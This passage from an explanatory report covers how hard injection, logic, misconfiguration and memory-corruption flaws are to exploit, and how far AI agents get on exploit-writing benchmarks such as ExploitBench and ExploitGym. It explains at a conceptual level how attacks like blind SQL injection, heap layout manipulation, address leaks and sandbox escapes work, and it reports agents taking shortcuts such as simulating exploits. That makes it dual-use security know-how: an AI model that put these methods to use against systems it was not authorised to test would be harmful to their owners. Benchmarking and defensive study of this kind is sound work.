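# How hard different software flaws are to exploit, and where AI help stops

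## Flaws, exploits and how they are counted

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never allowed. An attacker can use a flaw only after somebody works out an input that reaches it and turns it to the attacker's purpose. For some flaws one web request is enough, while others have taken specialists weeks. AI models now do part of this work, and their part grew quickly in 2026. How much work does it take to use a known flaw, and how much of that work can an AI model do?

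### From a flaw to an exploit

The *CWE Glossary*, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read something private, change something without permission, or stop the system from working. An *exploit* is the input or program that uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid.

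A *proof of concept* is an input that shows a flaw is real, often by making the program crash, without giving an attacker control. But people use the term loosely. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies it to code that would allow exploitation when somebody runs it, which is close to a full exploit. So a report that an AI model "wrote a proof of concept" can mean either that the model showed a flaw was real or that it wrote something close to a full exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Lee and Brumley argue that existing tests leave out the hard part, getting from a crash to control, because they treat a crash as a successful exploit.

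Public collections of proofs of concept are a poor guide to how many flaws people can exploit. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published examples and write-ups by mid-August 2026. The most common reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. AI-generated fakes had become common for flaws that drew a lot of attention.

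An attacker's work also depends on whether the flaw is already known. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know of, and an *n-day* is one that somebody has already disclosed or patched. An attacker with an n-day can compare the old code with the repaired code and see roughly where the mistake was. With a zero-day, somebody first has to find the mistake. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, but that Google's researchers think n-days account for most of the growth in exploitation. They thought it possible that attackers were using AI tools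 to study patches and disclosure notices, though the counts alone cannot show whether this caused the growth.

The distinction also matters for interpreting tests of AI. Lee and Brumley gave each model a short description of the flaw and the code change that repaired it. Their test therefore measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into an exploit, not whether it could have found the flaw.

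### Four classes of flaw

In an **injection flaw**, a program treats data from a user as part of a command or query. For example, the search box on a shop's website may paste a customer's words into a query written in SQL, the language of most databases. Certain characters, such as quotation marks, mark where data ends and instructions begin. MITRE's glossary breaks the failure into steps: the program reads the input, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, builds it into the query and sends the query to the database, which processes it. The database cannot distinguish the shop's instructions from the customer's at that point.

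With a **logic flaw**, the program runs exactly as written, but its rules permit something they should not. An online shop might accept the same discount code as often as a customer enters it, because nobody wrote a rule limiting each code to one use. The program does not crash or show an error message. MITRE discourages the popular label "business logic" in its own classification, and notes that recognising these flaws requires knowing what the business intended.

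A **misconfiguration** occurs when someone sets up a system so that it allows access it should block. For example, a company might store customer files in an online folder that anyone with the address can read. The fix is to change the setting. The software itself may be faultless, so its maker may have nothing to patch.

**Memory corruption** covers flaws that let an input read or change memory it should not be able to reach. Suppose a photo viewer multiplies an image's width by its height to decide how much memory to reserve. If the file gives enormous dimensions, the product can exceed the largest number the program can store and wrap round to a small one. The viewer then reserves too little memory, and the image data overwrites the memory next to it. MITRE uses an arithmetic overflow that leads to a memory overflow, as here, as its example of a *chain*, in which one weakness creates the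 conditions for another. Memory flaws occur mostly in programs written in C and C++. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a simple web injection often needs only a few lines of exploit code, while a memory flaw can require an attacker to manipulate the program's data and memory layout at several stages.

### CVE, CWE and KEV

Evidence about flaws depends on three reference systems with similar names. The first, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number so that professionals know they are discussing the same one, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. Software makers, open-source projects, research groups and companies that run reward schemes for finding flaws are among the bodies authorised to assign the numbers. A published record needs little more than the number, a prose description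 and one public reference. It need not contain an exploit or an estimate of how long one would take to write.

The number of CVE records more than doubled from about 47,800 in 2025 to about 109,300 in 2026 up to 5 December, according to the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from those records. Epoch AI dates a large jump to around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find flaws on its own. But the number of records depends on reporting habits as much as on the number of flaws. The Linux project began to assign its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gave them to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Google's researchers note that cloud companies often repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a number, which lowers the totals.

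The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns a number to each type of mistake, whereas CVE assigns one to each individual flaw. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* lists SQL injection as CWE-89 and writing past the end of a reserved piece of memory as CWE-787. Thousands of CVE records can share one CWE type, and researchers who want to know which kinds of flaw attackers favour usually start by sorting CVE records by type.

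The sorting is less dependable than it looks. Much of it has come from NIST, the US standards institute, whose analysts add a CWE type and a severity score to records in the National Vulnerability Database. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the analysts could not keep up, even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025. So in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to cover every record, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or in critical products such as operating systems and browsers. Any later tally that relies on NIST's labels will over-represent those groups.

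The four classes also fit the numbering unevenly. Injection and memory corruption have clear CWE types, but logic flaws are scattered across many, partly because MITRE avoids the general label. A misconfigured folder at a single company will normally have no CVE number, since a CVE record describes a flaw in a product. That gap is serious. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports that, according to CISA, intruders often break into the core of a network through exploitable configurations and valid passwords, and product flaws are not their main way in.

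The third system is CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. CISA also counts failed attempts, including attacks on a *honeypot*, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. It does not count scanning for vulnerable machines or a researcher's proof of concept.

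A KEV entry affects how soon federal civilian agencies must repair a flaw. CISA set up the catalogue in 2021 under a directive that required these agencies to repair the listed flaws by set dates. A new directive replaced that one in June 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026), the deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker gains. Agencies have three days to repair flaws with the worst combination of these factors.

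A flaw from September 2026 shows these systems working together. Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls who may join a company's network, did not properly check who was sending it certain requests. Cisco gave the flaw, CVE-2026-76460, the maximum severity score of 10 in its advisory of 16 September. CISA added it to KEV the same day and gave agencies until 19 September to repair exposed systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*. Of the four classes, it is closest to the logic flaws, because the software failed to enforce a rule about who may do what, though a successful attacker could then run commands with full control of the device.

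The number of flaws counted as exploited depends on who is counting. CISA added 324 entries to its KEV catalogue between 1 January and 27 November 2026, compared with 245 in all of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). That is about three for every thousand CVE records published in the same months, although 42 of the entries were flaws with CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier. Google's group found that attackers had used one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 up to August. VulnCheck, which keeps a wider catalogue, had added 1,363 exploited flaws during the year, about 1.4% of new records, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck's total is more than four times CISA's for roughly the same period.

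By all three counts, only a small fraction of known flaws are exploited, but the rest are not necessarily hard to exploit. Many are in products that few people run, and an attacker who already has one way in does not need a second. Evidence of an attack can also take months to surface. CISA states that ease of exploitation is not a criterion for its KEV catalogue, so a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence about how much work an exploit would take.

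### Agents, harnesses and success checks

Measuring the work directly means giving a flaw to an AI model and watching how far it gets. The model usually runs as an *agent*, using tools in a loop to read code, run commands, look at the results and decide what to try next. The software around the model, called the *harness*, supplies the tools, sets a budget and gives the model a way to check its work.

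In ExploitBench, the harness gives the agent a sealed-off computing environment with V8's source code, prebuilt copies of the vulnerable program and a debugger for inspecting it as it runs. The agent has six tools, one of which submits an attempt for grading, and may take up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a spending limit penalises models with expensive suppliers and a time limit penalises slow models. They point to ExploitGym, another test, in which a two-hour limit let some models take about eight times as many turns as others.

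A score therefore describes a model together with its harness and budget. To separate these, Lee and Brumley ran models under a uniform harness, then with coaching during the attempt, and then inside each developer's own command-line tool.

The harness or the tester also needs a rule for deciding whether an attempt worked. The simplest rule counts a crash as success. ExploitBench has a strict version, in which the same input must crash the vulnerable program but let the repaired one run normally to its end. This rules out crashes with an unrelated cause. Passing this check proves that the agent reached and triggered the flaw, though the agent may still have no control over what happens next.

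A stronger check hides a secret that only a working exploit should reach. In a test on a website, the secret might be a database entry that ordinary visitors cannot see. ExploitBench applies the idea to memory. Each time, the grader puts a new random number in a region that the agent's code should not be able to read and requires the code to return it, so a memorised answer fails. Designers must still ensure that the agent cannot get the secret another way, for example through a mistake in the test.

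Other tests use a *judge model*, a second AI model that reviews the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. Lee and Brumley say that ExploitGym and Patch-to-PoC, a Linux kernel test, both did this. They argue that a judge model introduces its own biases and errors, and may not reliably distinguish an agent that demonstrates control from one that merely claims it. They are describing rivals to their own test, but their objection is fair for memory corruption, where a program can check the result. It is weaker for logic flaws. If a shop's checkout accepts a discount code twice, nothing crashes and there may be no secret to retrieve, so the tester must either write a check for that shop's rules or use a judge model.

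Even a sound pass-or-fail check loses information, because an agent that almost succeeded scores the same as one that never found the faulty code. ExploitBench instead records 16 achievements in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code up to *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code they choose. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of exploitation by long-running agents, uses the same tiers and reports separately how often agents reach the top two.

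### Kinds of evidence

Tests are one of five kinds of evidence on how far AI models get, and each can answer a different part of the question.

- Reasoning from how the flaws behave can show which steps an exploit of each class has to include.
- Records of real attacks can show which flaws attackers chose to use and, in a few cases, whether AI wrote the exploit.
- Controlled tests can show where a particular model stops, with a given harness and budget, on flaws that the testers already understand.
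- Large runs against up-to-date software can show whether models find and exploit flaws that nobody had reported.
- Studies of human users can show *uplift*, meaning how much better experts or novices do with AI than without it.

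## Why injection flaws, logic flaws and misconfigurations need little exploit engineering

Six properties largely decide how much engineering an exploit needs. Some belong to the flaw itself and others to the system around it.

- The number of steps. If an exploit has ten steps and each works nine times out of ten, the whole exploit works only about one time in three.
- Hidden state, meaning facts about the running system that the attacker cannot see but has to get right, such as the name of a database table or the position of an object in memory.
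- Repeatability, or whether the same input gives the same result every time.
- Feedback. A failed try may return a detailed error message, a vague apology or nothing at all.
- Transfer, or whether an exploit that works on one installation also works on others.
- The cost of failure. A failed try may cost the attacker a second of waiting, or it may crash the target and alert its owner.

An attacker who can send a thousand guesses and read the reply to each does not need to know a program's hidden state beforehand. CSET notes that programs in languages such as PHP, Python and Java tend to handle failure gracefully, so an attacker can try again. With memory corruption, by contrast, a wrong guess often crashes the program.

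### A login form that pastes text into a query

A login program might take the text a visitor types as a name and password and paste it into the gaps in a database query, in effect "find the user whose name is ... and whose password is ...". If the database finds a match, the program lets the visitor in.

In a login form vulnerable to SQL injection, a visitor who types a quotation mark in the name box ends the name early, and the database processes whatever follows as part of the query. The visitor can then add a condition that is always true, so the database returns a match whatever the password. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry for SQL injection, lists logging in as another user without knowing the password as a possible consequence.

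SQL injection requires hardly any programming because the database software can already search, change and delete records. The attacker only has to write a request in SQL, which is publicly documented. In one of MITRE's examples, a short addition turns a query for one user's items into a query for every item in the table. Some database products can also run operating system commands, so an attacker may be able to take control of the machine through a web form.

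SQL injection is easy to exploit in nearly every respect. An attack can take a single request, and the same input normally gives the same result. The details hidden from the attacker are mainly the query's structure and the table names, and MITRE warns that error messages that reveal this structure help attackers adjust their input. A failed attempt usually produces an error page while the site keeps running.

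Injection attacks also transfer well between programs. According to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers in 2008 with one attack string that worked against many different programs. But database products differ, so text that adds a second command after the first will run on some and cause an error on others.

### Five related flaws compared

Several other flaws arise in a similar way, when text from outside reaches a part of the system that acts on it. In *command injection*, the program pastes the text into a command for the operating system. In *path traversal*, the program uses the text to build a file name, and the attacker's text points to a file outside the folder that visitors may read. In *cross-site scripting*, a website puts unchecked text into a page, and visitors' browsers run it as code.

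A program can pack data into a compact form to store or send it. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) defines *unsafe deserialization* as handling such data from an untrusted source without proper checks. Unpacking the data can trigger routines that already exist in the program, so an attacker who controls the data may be able to choose which routines run.

| Flaw | Steps | What the attacker must learn | Same result each time? | What a failed try returns | Transfer | Cost of failure |
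|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Often one request | Shape of the query, table names | Usually | An error, a changed page or only a delay | Wide, with changes for each database product | Low |
| Command injection | Often one request | Operating system, place of the text in the command | Usually | Command output, an error or nothing | Wide within one operating system | Usually low |
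| Path traversal | Often one request | Location of the wanted file | Yes | Usually "not found" | Wide, since many files have standard locations | Very low |
| Unsafe deserialization | Build the data, then send it | Which code libraries the program has loaded | Usually | Often a general error | To systems with the same libraries | Usually low |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant the text, then wait for a victim | How the page and browser treat the text | Depends on the victim's browser and login | The attacker can check in their own browser | Wide within one product | Low |

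Of the five, deserialization flaws generally take the most work to exploit. The attacker usually cannot write instructions directly and has to combine routines already present in the program. However, researchers have published ready-made combinations for common libraries, which an attacker may be able to reuse.

An easy exploit may not achieve much. Chen, Li and colleagues, who tested how well language models draft exploits, describe path traversal as often an early step in an attack. For example, an attacker who reads a file containing passwords still needs somewhere to use them. Cross-site scripting usually works only if another person opens the affected page.

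Command injection depends so little on the particular machine that a few lines of code can imitate it. *ReproBench* (September 2026) tested AI agents on reproducing known flaws in device software. In half of the command injection runs, the agents went straight to a Python simulation without ever obtaining the real software. They tried to get the real software more often for buffer overflows, a kind of memory corruption, because the result depends on how the program lays out its memory. A simulation can illustrate the mistake but is not evidence that an exploit would work on the device.

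### Logic flaws are easy to use and hard to find

PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, a guide from a company that makes web testing tools, describes a bank transfer form that checks only whether the amount exceeds the sender's balance. If a customer enters -$1,000, the transfer passes the check and the money moves from the recipient to the sender. The attacker only has to enter a negative amount, though they may have to get past a check in the browser first.

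Authentication bypasses, which let someone in without the proper login, can be just as simple. Many websites ask for a password on one page and a code on the next. PortSwigger explains that an attacker can skip the second page if the site never checks that the visitor completed it.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test for AI agents built from 132 publicly disclosed logic flaws, describes a real flaw in a log management program. The program let ordinary users create access tokens, which work like passwords, for their own accounts. It checked whether a user could create tokens, but not whether the token was for the user's own account. An ordinary user could therefore request an administrator's token, and the program returned the same success message as for a legitimate request.

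Someone who knows about a logic flaw that lets a forbidden request succeed can use it within minutes. The hard part is noticing that the request should have failed. A crash often reveals memory corruption, and an error message often reveals SQL injection. A logic flaw produces no such sign, so automatic analysis may miss it, as MITRE's *Business Logic Errors* notes.

An automatic tool also needs a rule to check against. In *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues pointed out that one general rule covers injection in every application, namely that outside text must not reach a sensitive operation unchecked. A tool built on that rule works on many programs. But a rule such as "each customer may use a coupon once" is specific to one shop. Design documents might state it, but Felmetsger and colleagues wrote that such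 documents are almost never available for web applications.

Felmetsger and colleagues tried to infer the rules from the applications themselves. They recorded each application in normal use and looked for patterns that always held, such as free shipping applying only to carts with more than five items. If the code enforced a pattern on one route but not on another, their tool reported a possible flaw. It found previously unknown flaws in real applications, but it would tend to miss a rule that developers had not enforced anywhere in the code.

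Even a human tester may not be sure whether a behavior is a flaw. *Exploiting Logical Flaws*, a 2012 paper, describes a link that a website shows to some customers and not to others. If another customer manages to open it, that could be a breach, or the site may have been using the link for targeted marketing, with no reason to keep anyone out.

Some missing rules are easier to guess. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and Melo, 2026) gives the example of a page that requires a login but then returns any invoice the visitor asks for, without checking whose it is. Almost anyone who saw this would recognise it as wrong. Spotting it in a large program is harder because the flaw is a missing check, which a text search cannot find.

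Yang and colleagues tested agents using models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and published the results in October 2026. The agents' most common failure was that they did not work out who should be barred from doing what. This supports the view that finding these flaws is harder than exploiting them, but the agents had to do both in the same attempt, so the test did not measure the two separately.

### Misconfigurations

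A misconfiguration is often as easy to use as a logic flaw. The attacker opens the address of an exposed folder or logs in with the manufacturer's default password. Misconfigurations tend to be easier to find than logic flaws, because companies repeat the same mistakes and a scanning program can check thousands of systems for them. Deciding whether a setting is a mistake still takes judgement, since a company may leave a folder of press photographs open on purpose and a folder of customer files open by accident, with identical settings on both.

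These mistakes are common. The software security non-profit OWASP based its 2025 ranking, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, on data from more than 2.8 million applications. Broken access control, which includes the invoice example, ranks first and affected 3.73% of tested applications on average. Misconfiguration ranks second, at 3.00%. Injection ranks fifth, although it has the most CVE records of any category. OWASP cautions that its data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically, so they may undercount flaws that take knowledge of a business to find.

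### When these flaws take more work

The attacker at the toy login form could see at once whether the attempt had worked. In *blind* injection, the database still acts on the attacker's text, but the website does not show the result. In PortSwigger's training exercise *Blind SQL injection with time delays and information retrieval*, the site responds the same way whether the query finds something, finds nothing or fails, so the attacker can only make the database pause if a chosen condition is true and time the reply.

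In blind injection, each reply answers one yes-or-no question. If a password has 20 characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, an attacker who halves the possibilities with each question needs up to six questions per character, or about 120 requests in total. Ordinary injection might return the whole password in one request. A slow network makes the timing of replies less reliable, so some questions need repeating. But a short script can send all the questions because they have the same form, so blind injection adds many requests but little skilled work.

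Many websites also use a *web application firewall*, a filter that blocks requests resembling known attacks. The filter may block a string that worked elsewhere, and the attacker may see only a refusal instead of a useful database error. MITRE rates this defence as moderately effective, because a filter may not cover every route into the program and attackers may find a malformed input that gets past it and still works. Filters can also block legitimate customers, such as someone named O'Reilly, because SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where text ends.

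Filters do much less against logic flaws. In ITPro's *What are business logic vulnerabilities?*, James Sherlow, an engineering director at the vendor Cequence Security, says no single test or signature can catch them because the abuse differs in every application. Most filters would treat the negative bank transfer like any other transfer.

A login adds another obstacle. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports that agents often ran exploit code without triggering the flaw when the target needed a login or a complicated setup. Their performance fell by more than a third when they received incomplete login information.

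Finding access control flaws may require several accounts, since the tester must check whether one user can reach what belongs to another. According to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, most people scan an application as an ordinary user and perhaps as an administrator, though it could have twenty roles. Checking each of twenty roles against every other would take 380 comparisons per function.

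Careless testing can also destroy the evidence. In one run by Yang and colleagues, an agent using GLM 5.2 had to test whether one user could delete another user's login key. It deleted the key from the owner's account first, which left nothing to test. About a quarter of the failures in their main test were similar practical mistakes, such as losing track of accounts or repeating the same attempt. So even a flaw that needs only one improper request may take careful preparation.

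Business processes with several stages are harder still to test. PortSwigger describes a shop that gives 10% off orders above 1,000 dollars but does not recheck the total afterwards. A customer can fill the cart, get the discount and then remove the unwanted items. A tester who stopped when the discount appeared would miss the flaw, so PortSwigger advises following a process to its end. For less familiar processes, such as freight billing or insurance claims, a tester may first have to learn how the business works.

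Researchers had automated part of this work before language models could help. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (2014) describes a method that learned patterns from recordings of users' network traffic and generated tests based on common attacks. The method found 10 previously unknown logic flaws in seven online shopping applications.

### Why language models might be good at this

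Injection exploits are mostly short pieces of text in SQL, JavaScript or an operating system's command language, and the application's replies are usually text too. A language model can read an error message and revise its next attempt. *AXE* (2026) describes several earlier systems that treat web exploitation as a loop in which agents probe an application and interpret its responses.

CSET concludes that models can already write exploits for simple web flaws, often with only minor changes by a person. It argues that models have learned from the exploitation methods widely available online, and that these flaws are often variations on one another.

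Both arguments are plausible but still need testing. Public examples include memory corruption as well as web flaws. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected exploits for more than 4,500 flaws from a public archive. SQL injection made up 18.7% of the set and memory buffer errors 17.9%. They had filtered the collection, so these are not the proportions on the internet as a whole. Still, a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why memory corruption is harder to exploit. How much of one exploit an attacker can reuse in the next probably matters more.

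Their results, published in June 2026, give some support to the idea that models handle simple text patterns well. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 13.5 out of 26 on path traversal and 6.6 on flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. Further training on the collected exploits raised the remote code score to 9.4 but lowered the path traversal score to 10.2, so more examples do not always help. The scores are only weak evidence that the exploits work, because GPT-5.2 graded the drafts against reference exploits instead of running them.

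*CVE-Factory* (February 2026) offers mixed evidence from repairing flaws. Ten models repaired roughly 38% to 47% of injection flaws such as SQL and command injection, compared with 27.1% of access control flaws. But they repaired only 17.9% of path traversal flaws and 10.8% of code injection flaws, which also involve text that a program handles wrongly. The evidence is also indirect, because a repair has to close every route to the flaw, while an exploit needs only one.

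Some of the agents' apparent skill at finding flaws may come from remembering published ones. When Yang and colleagues restored the real software names in 20 of their tasks, the agents' success rate nearly doubled.

If the arguments about text and training data are right, agents should do better on web flaws that return readable answers than on blind ones. They should also find it much easier to exploit a logic flaw after being told which rule it breaks than to discover that rule themselves.

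## What an exploit for memory corruption must do in hardened software

Memory corruption only damages some of a program's data, and the attacker has to turn that damage into control in stages. SQL injection, by contrast, gives the attacker a ready-made language for commands.

### From a crash to control

Suppose a chat program keeps each visitor's nickname in a *buffer*, a piece of memory with room for 16 characters. The next eight bytes hold a *pointer*, a number the program uses to find the visitor's message in memory. The program copies the nickname into the buffer without checking its length.

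The attacker first has to trigger the flaw, which takes knowledge of how input reaches the faulty code. A nickname of 24 characters fills the buffer and replaces the pointer with letters. When the program next looks for the message, it goes to a meaningless address and crashes. Some overflows are harmless. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of code that copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. A modern compiler would reserve 16 bytes for the buffer, so the extra two bytes fit in the reserved space.

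In a real program, the pointer is rarely so conveniently placed. Programs take much of their memory from a shared pool, the *heap*, and the position of each block depends on what the program reserved and released earlier. The attacker therefore sends ordinary-looking requests to change the heap's layout until something worth overwriting lies next to the buffer. To do this, the attacker must understand the allocator, the code that assigns blocks.

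The attacker can then replace the pointer with a chosen address instead of random letters. When the visitor saves a new message, the program writes it to that address, and when the program displays the message, it shows whatever is stored there. The attacker now has a *primitive*, a small, dependable ability gained from a flaw. Finding one can take oddly specialised knowledge. Ptacek (2026), who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, recalls in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that exploit developers studied how font libraries arrange their data in memory because font code gave them the control they needed for reliable exploits.

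The attacker also needs to know which address to choose. Operating systems place a program's code and data at random positions, so the attacker has to leak an address. In the chat program, a nickname of exactly 16 characters might leave no room for the marker that ends it. The program would then display the nickname followed by the bytes of the pointer. One leaked address often lets the attacker calculate many others, because distances within a region of memory stay the same. To do so, the attacker has to know the layout of the compiled program and its libraries.

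An exploit usually needs more than one write. If visitors can change their nicknames as often as they like, the attacker can redirect the pointer repeatedly to read and write anywhere in the program's memory. In V8, a JavaScript engine, the attacker must do this in two rounds, because a barrier separates the engine's data from the rest of the program. Lee and Brumley therefore score reading and writing inside the barrier separately from doing so beyond it.

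To take control of execution, the attacker overwrites an address that the program will soon jump to, such as the address a function returns to when it finishes. This requires precision and knowledge of the processor and of how functions pass data to one another. In htget, one of the programs that Avgerinos and colleagues exploited, writing too far past the return address damaged a value that the function still needed, so the program crashed before it could return to the attacker's chosen address.

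In a browser, an attacker who gains control of execution may still achieve little, because the code that handles web pages runs in a *sandbox*, a boundary that limits which files and system functions it can reach. Escaping the sandbox usually takes a second flaw, either in a more privileged part of the browser or in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The attacker may have to repeat most of the earlier stages to exploit that second flaw.

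The exploit also has to be reliable. Avgerinos and colleagues note that just starting a program by a different file path changes its memory layout, and that most proofs of concept in popular advisories don't work without being modified. To make an exploit reliable, its developer has to know how target machines differ and test it extensively.

### What each mitigation blocks

A *mitigation* makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Hardened software uses several at once, which obstruct different stages of an exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on 898 real flaws, describes how canaries, address randomization and V8's internal sandbox work. In the table, the *stack* is the region of memory where functions keep temporary data and return addresses.

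| Mitigation | How it works | Stage it obstructs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Places a secret value before the return address and checks it before the function returns | Taking control by overrunning a buffer on the stack | Does not protect the heap, and a leak can reveal the value |
| Address randomization | Puts code and data at unpredictable positions | Any stage that needs an address, so the attacker must first leak one | One leaked address can reveal a whole region |
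| Non-executable memory | Stops the processor from running data as code | Running code that the attacker supplied | The attacker can reuse code already in the program |
| Control-flow protection | Allows jumps only to approved places; a *shadow stack* keeps a second copy of return addresses | Taking control of execution | Does not stop harmful changes to data |
| V8 heap sandbox | Replaces raw pointers with positions in a table | Going from the engine's data to the rest of memory | The barrier may have flaws of its own |
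| Process sandbox | Restricts what the program may ask of the operating system | Doing damage after taking control | A second flaw may open a way out |
| Hardware memory tagging | Gives each block of memory and its pointers matching tags; the processor stops the program if they differ | Triggering the flaw and gaining a primitive | Tags can match by chance, and a leak can reveal them |

Memory tagging, which Apple has built into recent iPhones, acts earliest. If the nickname and the pointer are in separate blocks with different tags, the processor can stop the program as soon as the nickname runs past the end of its block. But if both are in the same block, they share a tag and the processor doesn't detect the overflow. Tags in Arm's design are also only four bits long, which allows 16 values, so a pointer with a random tag has a one in 16 chance of matching.

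### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

Attackers get past many of these defences by reusing code that a program already contains. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how this technique developed. The classic stack overflow exploit included its own machine code. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that an attacker could instead redirect execution to code in the standard C library, which the target had already loaded. By 2000 others were chaining several pieces of existing code together.

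An attacker can even make a program's own memory-management code write data for them. Bratus and colleagues describe an allocator that kept its free blocks in a linked list, with each block storing the addresses of its neighbours. An overflow could change those addresses, so that when the allocator later updated the list, the attacker controlled both what it wrote and where.

Each borrowed piece acts like an instruction, and together they form what Bratus called a *weird machine*. In a conference talk, Dullien (2011) described exploitation as setting up, instantiating and programming such a machine, and noted that most of its possible moves immediately cause a crash.

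*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) later made the idea precise. It starts from the program that the developers meant to write, which has a set of permitted states and rules for moving between them. Memory corruption puts the computer into a *weird state*, one that matches none of the permitted states. The code keeps running and applies its usual rules to this state, so each new input produces another state that nobody planned. The attacker's inputs now act as instructions, and an exploit is a series of them that breaks one of the program's security rules. These instructions are undocumented, so the attacker has to work out what each one does.

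Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret, and the server then deletes the pair. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and let an imaginary attacker flip one bit of memory at any moment.

One version of the server keeps its pairs of passwords and secrets in a linked list. The attacker flips a bit in a link, so the server reads the next record from the wrong starting point and treats a secret the attacker stored earlier as a password. When the attacker sends that secret as the password, the server deletes the misread record, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can work out. The attacker then sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

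The other version keeps the pairs in a plain table with no links. Dullien proved that the same bit flip gives the attacker no significant advantage there. An attacker without the bit flip could achieve the same results with at most 10,000 extra requests, which is few compared with the about four billion possible passwords. So how hard a flaw is to exploit depends heavily on the data structures around it.

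The attacker did not change the order in which the code ran in either version, so perfect control-flow protection would not have detected the attack. Dullien suggests that attackers prefer to take control of execution because it frees them from the weird machine and lets them program the processor, whose instructions are documented. Dullien also argues that a defence which blocks only one technique may require extra effort from attackers only once, since they can reuse a workaround against the same target. Defences that detect corruption and stop the program, such as memory tagging, should last longer.

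The same theory explains why experts often misjudge which flaws matter. A single working program for the weird machine is enough to show that a flaw is exploitable, but showing that it isn't would require ruling out every possible program. Dullien lists several flaws that much of the field wrongly dismissed as unusable, including random bit flips caused by faulty hardware.

### Kernels and browser compilers

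Kernels are harder to exploit than ordinary programs, and Wang and colleagues give four reasons. Everything running on the machine shares the kernel's heap, so other activity disturbs the attacker's arrangement of memory. Many kernel flaws are *races*, which appear only when two operations overlap at the right moment, and the attacker cannot fully control the timing. Kernels also behave differently across versions and configurations, so an exploit may need a new strategy for each build. Debugging a kernel requires a special set-up, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

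*SoK*, a survey of automated work on Linux kernel flaws, concludes that writing exploits for these flaws typically requires highly skilled labour. But experts do not always use the best methods. In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how changes in the kernel's heap affect exploit reliability. Their method of stabilising exploits outperformed that of professional security researchers by 67.86%.

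In browsers, *just-in-time compilers* add a different difficulty. V8 uses them to run JavaScript quickly by translating frequently used code into machine code while a page is open. These compilers assume, for example, that a certain value will always be a number, and leave out checks that the assumption makes unnecessary. If a flaw causes a compiler to leave out a needed check, the machine code may treat one kind of data as another.

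To exploit such a flaw, the attacker has to write JavaScript that leads the compiler to make the wrong assumption, run it often enough for the compiler to translate it, and then break the assumption. According to Lee and Brumley, this takes reasoning about how the compiler's optimisation steps interact and when compilation happens. They also found that these flaws rarely cause a crash, so the attacker may not get even that first sign of progress. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a five-line test input crashed only a debugging version of V8, while the ordinary version gave a harmless error message.

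The difficulty also depends on the attacker. In Lee and Brumley's tests of May 2026, the type of flaw made a large difference for publicly available models but almost none for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model at the time.

### Automation before language models

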